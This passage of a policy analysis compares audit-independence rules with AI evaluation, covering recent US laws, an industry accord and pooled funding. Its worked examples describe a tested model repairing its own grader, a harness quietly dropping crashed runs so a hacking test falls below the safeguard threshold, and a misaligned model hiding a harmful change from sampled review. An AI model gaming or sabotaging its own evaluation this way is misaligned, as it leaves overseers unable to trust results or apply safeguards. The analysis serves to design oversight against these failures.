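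SB 315 also requires developers to publish a safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists third-party evaluations and the risks of using models internally among the subjects the framework must cover. Letting M5 repair its own tests is an internal use of a model. If a developer included a provenance rule for such repairs in its framework, the yearly auditor could plausibly check whether staff had followed it. This may be the quickest way to give such a rule some legal force in the United States, but it depends on a developer choosing to write one.

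California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, regulates the evaluators instead (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant is free of any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. The organisation may charge that party market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. The law doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations.

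An evaluator that relied on M5 to maintain its harness would arguably depend operationally on M5's maker. Operational dependence more likely refers to ordinary business ties, but the agency could clarify this in its criteria. Applicants also have to describe the benchmarks, technologies and methods they propose to use, and the agency could ask which models wrote them. Neither step would require a new law.

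CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can take an audit into account, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

California also enacted AB 1405 in September. According to CIO Dive, the law creates a state register that AI auditors must join by 2029 and sets standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

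### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. Auditing has comparable elements, but laws govern who may be an auditor and set penalties for auditors who break the rules. Kalkar and colleagues fear that the accord will devalue independent verification by endorsing a system in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators.

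Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to place outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI made a matching promise. Kalkar and colleagues describe the planned access as "employee-like" and starting before a model's release. They report that Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice, and that disagreements over what evaluators may publish already threaten their independence. If Accenture also sells Anthropic other services or earns money from installing its models, an auditing regulator would want to know how much money is involved.

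Embedding evaluators could do more than any of the laws to reveal who or what wrote a harness. An evaluator with an employee's access to the code could see M5 changing its own grader and ask the company to run the earlier version alongside the new one. But neither company appears to have promised access to evaluation code specifically. An embedded evaluator may also be asked to help fix a parser that breaks two days before a release, and if they agree, they will soon be reviewing their own work.

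### The rules side by side

The table compares five auditing rules with their closest equivalents for AI-written harnesses. The equivalents are inferences, and nobody has adopted them as rules.

| Auditing rule | Equivalent for a harness | Closest existing AI provision or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors can't audit the output of a system they built | A tested model can't repair its own harness | Kalkar and colleagues would stop evaluators selling advice to companies they assess |
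| Auditors test information from the client's systems | Evaluators test a laboratory's harness before relying on it | AAL-2 auditors repeat some evaluations |
| Audit partners rotate | Laboratories change their grader models | A proposal to rotate outside assessors |
| Limits on fees from a client | Limits on free model access | Disclosure of financial dependence under AEF-1 |
| Auditors disclose their relationships with the client | Laboratories and evaluators share provenance records | Conflict-of-interest disclosure under AEF-1 |

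#### Self-review

The ban on self-review applies to auditors, not to the companies they audit. A company's own bookkeepers may write the software that calculates its revenue, and may repair it just before an audit. A laboratory that lets M5 repair its harness is in the same position as that company, so an exact copy of the auditing rule wouldn't prohibit the repair, but it would prohibit an outside evaluator from using M5 to write a test of M5.

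BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* explains a similar division of roles in ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audits. One party, which may be the company itself, measures something, and another, the practitioner, gives assurance about the measurement. Many AI evaluations have no practitioner. If a laboratory measures M5 with its own harness and releases M5 based on the score, the measurement also has to serve as the audit. That makes a ban on M5 repairing the harness easier to defend, even though the ban goes further than the auditing rule.

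Such a ban would be of little use unless it also covered M4 and any code from M5 that an engineer pastes into the grader. Auditors, similarly, can't escape self-review by splitting the work between departments or by having a client's clerk copy their software's figures. Under a ban this broad, a laboratory whose engineers use only its own models would have to write the grader by hand or buy a rival's model.

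#### Testing the laboratory's harness

The duty to test a client's information applies more easily to AI evaluation, because it is already meant for cases where the client built the software. An outside evaluator can test a harness's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with the transcripts, but testing completeness requires a different method and is easier to forget.

Suppose a laboratory runs M5 400 times on a test of hacking skill and will add safeguards if more than 15% of the runs succeed. A coding model has changed the harness to discard runs that end in a crash. The harness discards 60 runs and counts 34 successes in the other 340, which is 10%. But in 30 of the discarded runs, M5 had broken into the target before the crash. The true rate is 64 in 400, or 16%, so the laboratory should have added the safeguards.

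An evaluator who rereads all 340 remaining transcripts will find every verdict correct. The evaluator can find the missing runs only by starting from a record that the harness can't change, such as the computing cluster's list of jobs, and looking for each job in the results. Auditors use delivery papers in the same way. Repeating the evaluation with the same harness, as an AAL-2 auditor might, doesn't help because the harness will discard the crashed runs again.

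Benchmarking requires an unchanged program, so a harness that models edit every week would rarely qualify. However, a good provenance record could show that the parser and grader had stayed the same.

#### Rotation

Audit partners rotate because they may grow too friendly with a client. With a grader model, the risk is that the models it grades can adapt to it. If a laboratory uses one grader's scores to train M4 and M5, both may learn to give the answers that grader rewards, including those it rewards by mistake. Using a different grader for the final test would help expose this. A newer model from the same family would help less, much as a new partner still comes from the same audit firm.

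A new grader also makes M5's score hard to compare with M4's, but the laboratory can solve this with little extra work by having both graders score the saved transcripts of both models. Auditors have no similarly easy option, because a company would have to pay for two full audits of the same year.

#### Fees and free access

Limits on fees don't cover free model access, because it isn't income. Suppose an evaluator has a yearly income of $4 million, including $300,000 in fees from M5's developer. Those fees are 7.5% of its income, which is below a 10% limit. If the developer also supplies free tokens worth $600,000, it provides $900,000 of the evaluator's $4.6 million in resources, or almost 20%.

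The developer could withdraw those tokens at any time. Adan and colleagues treat this as a question of control. In their scheme, an evaluator controls a charitable grant while it lasts but only partly controls credits from a provider. They applied the scheme to twelve evaluation projects in Africa and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. Evaluators who designed tests without controlling the computing, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence. In one exercise, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running the models.

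A cap on tokens would be a poor remedy, because an evaluator can't test a commercial model without access to it. Guaranteed access for a fixed period would better address the threat of withdrawal. A rule could also treat tokens for running tests differently from tokens for writing them. Under that rule, an evaluator could take as many tokens as it needs to test M5 but none to have M5 write the grader. METR, for example, accepts free tokens for both evaluation and engineering.

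#### Disclosure

A laboratory could show its provenance records only to its outside evaluator and publish a summary, much as an auditor's yearly letter goes privately to the audit committee. The records would need updating far more often than once a year, because a few engineers and a coding model can change a harness several times a day.

Auditors can usually list their own relationships, but an evaluator that writes its harness with a coding model may not know whether M5 learned from that model's output, since developers seldom name the sources of their synthetic data. Part of the duty therefore has to fall on the developer. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Similarly, if a developer won't disclose M5's lineage, the evaluator could treat M5 and the coding model as related.

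### Where the comparison fails

Auditing has no clear counterpart to model lineage. Its rules concern shares, jobs, fees and contracts, which can be traced through documents. Nobody considers two auditors less independent because they studied at the same university, even if both learned the same bad habit there. That is tolerable because auditors differ in other ways and each handles only a few clients. A single coding model, however, may write graders for dozens of organisations and make the same mistake in all of them.

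AI also has few qualified evaluators, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and the pool overlaps heavily with the staff and contractors of frontier companies. They cite earlier research that found much "cultural or social entanglement" between the two groups, whose members often think about AI risk in similar ways. No organization accredits AI evaluators yet, and the requirements for accreditation remain unsettled. Strict rules on shareholdings and previous jobs would shrink the pool further. Large multinationals already complain that they have too few auditors to choose from, even though they can choose among several firms with thousands of staff.

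An auditor who finds that a wholesaler's allowance is $196,000 too low can point to an accounting standard and a calculation. AI evaluators have no accepted standard for measuring whether a model could help someone build a weapon. NIST's *Outline* for a future standard on AI testing puts specific methods in an appendix because they vary so much and some are immature. Two honest evaluators with sound harnesses can therefore reach different scores without either being wrong, which makes it harder to show that an evaluator is biased. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a client's question.

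Even a well-defined AI test may not give the same result twice, whereas an invoice shows the same date each time an auditor checks it. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, published by Fathom, an organisation that backed SB 813, points out that the same input can produce different output because of a new version, a changed setting or chance.

Financial auditors also have more time. They report on a finished year, while an AI company wants results before a release that may be weeks away. Anthropic published system cards for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 4.8 in May and Opus 5 in July. An AAL-2 audit that began with one of these models could easily end after the next had replaced it. But harnesses often last longer than models, so an evaluator could test a laboratory's harness thoroughly between releases and check only what had changed just before the next one. Brundage and colleagues similarly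 advise examining slow-changing parts of a company periodically and reviewing fast-changing parts in response to events.

### Strict separation or internal controls

A strict rule might forbid any model related to the tested one from writing or repairing a test that decides which safeguards a product gets. Its supporters can cite Rumman Chowdhury, an AI evaluation specialist and co-author of Kalkar et al., who told a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". They can also cite Kalkar et al.'s example of the credit-rating agencies, which gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis while being paid by the banks that sold them.

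A flat ban also means that engineers do not have to judge which repairs are risky while under the kind of time pressure that Anthropic has described. It does not require anyone to show that the model is well aligned, which is difficult to do with tests that the model helped to repair.

The best argument against the ban is that separation can make tests worse. People wrote the flawed tests in SWE-bench, and a hurried person may write a poorer parser than M5 would. A laboratory that can't use its best model may also take longer to fix known faults. Research on auditing offers the ban little support, since companies whose auditors designed their financial systems did not have to correct their accounts noticeably more often. Supporters can answer that a hand-written parser fails for different reasons than M5 does, which makes its faults easier to find by comparison. That is a good reason to add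 a second, separate harness, but a weaker reason to ban M5 from working on the first.

The alternative is to let models write evaluation tooling without restrictions and check the result. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a similar division of labour for evaluations generally, in which a company's internal teams assess its models and third parties may confirm the findings or add methods and expertise. For AI-written harnesses, a laboratory would record every change, run known examples through the parser and grader, and let outsiders inspect a sample. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a technique from forensic laboratories, where supervisors slip test cases with known answers into routine work so that staff can't take special care over them. An AI laboratory could do the same with transcripts whose correct verdicts it knows, as long as it kept them from the models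 that repair the grader.

Sampling is more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. Suppose models make 950 changes to a harness and outsiders carefully read 60 of them, chosen at random. If one change in twenty is faulty, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty change is about 95%. If a misaligned model has hidden a single harmful change, the chance that the sample includes it is 60 in 950, or about 6%.

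Supporters of sampling can reply that outsiders needn't choose at random, since a provenance record would let them read every change to the parser and grader. But outsiders would still miss a harmful change to the environment, or a harmful change that they read but didn't understand.

Sampling therefore protects reasonably well against honest mistakes, which are probably more common, but only weakly against sabotage. Auditing combines the two approaches by requiring the auditor to be separate from the client and letting the client run its own systems under controls that the auditor tests. An equivalent rule for AI would let a laboratory use M5 on most of its harness, with records and sampling, while an outside evaluator kept M5 and related models away from its own tooling. A laboratory with no outside evaluator for a dangerous capability would have to provide some separation itself, at least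 by keeping M5 out of the grader.

### A pooled fund for assessments

In most of these arrangements, the developer pays its own evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that leading companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated at roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion a year. This is close to what large US companies pay for a financial audit. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, even $10 million could pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits.

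A non-profit organisation would run the fund, set minimum qualifications and approve evaluation methods. It would rotate assessors after a set period with one company and give them a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding. The plan is voluntary, so a company that disliked its assessors could stop paying.

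Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make payment compulsory, and would give neither companies nor evaluators a role in governing the fund. Their precedents include the fees that listed companies pay to support the PCAOB and those that drug companies pay for the review of new medicines. They would also set money aside for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use. The Gujarat experiment included both central payment and repeated measurements. Koivula and Tlaie's plan has central payment but no reserve for repeated tests. For AI-written harnesses, the reserve may be the more valuable feature, because it could pay for a second team to grade the same transcripts with different software.

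Neither proposal has become law, and neither deals with model lineage. A fund that picks the evaluator can stop a developer from choosing a friendly one, but the evaluator may still use the developer's model to write its grader. The fund could require a provenance record before paying and refuse to pay for graders written by a model related to the one being tested.

A fund might also create a new shared fault. The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would pay for reusable methods that every evaluator could adopt. If all evaluators then used the same harness, a mistake in it would affect every company's results, as Irregular's misconfigured environment affected four companies. The fund could instead commission two harnesses from teams that used unrelated coding models, and pay people to investigate each transcript for which the two harnesses gave different results.
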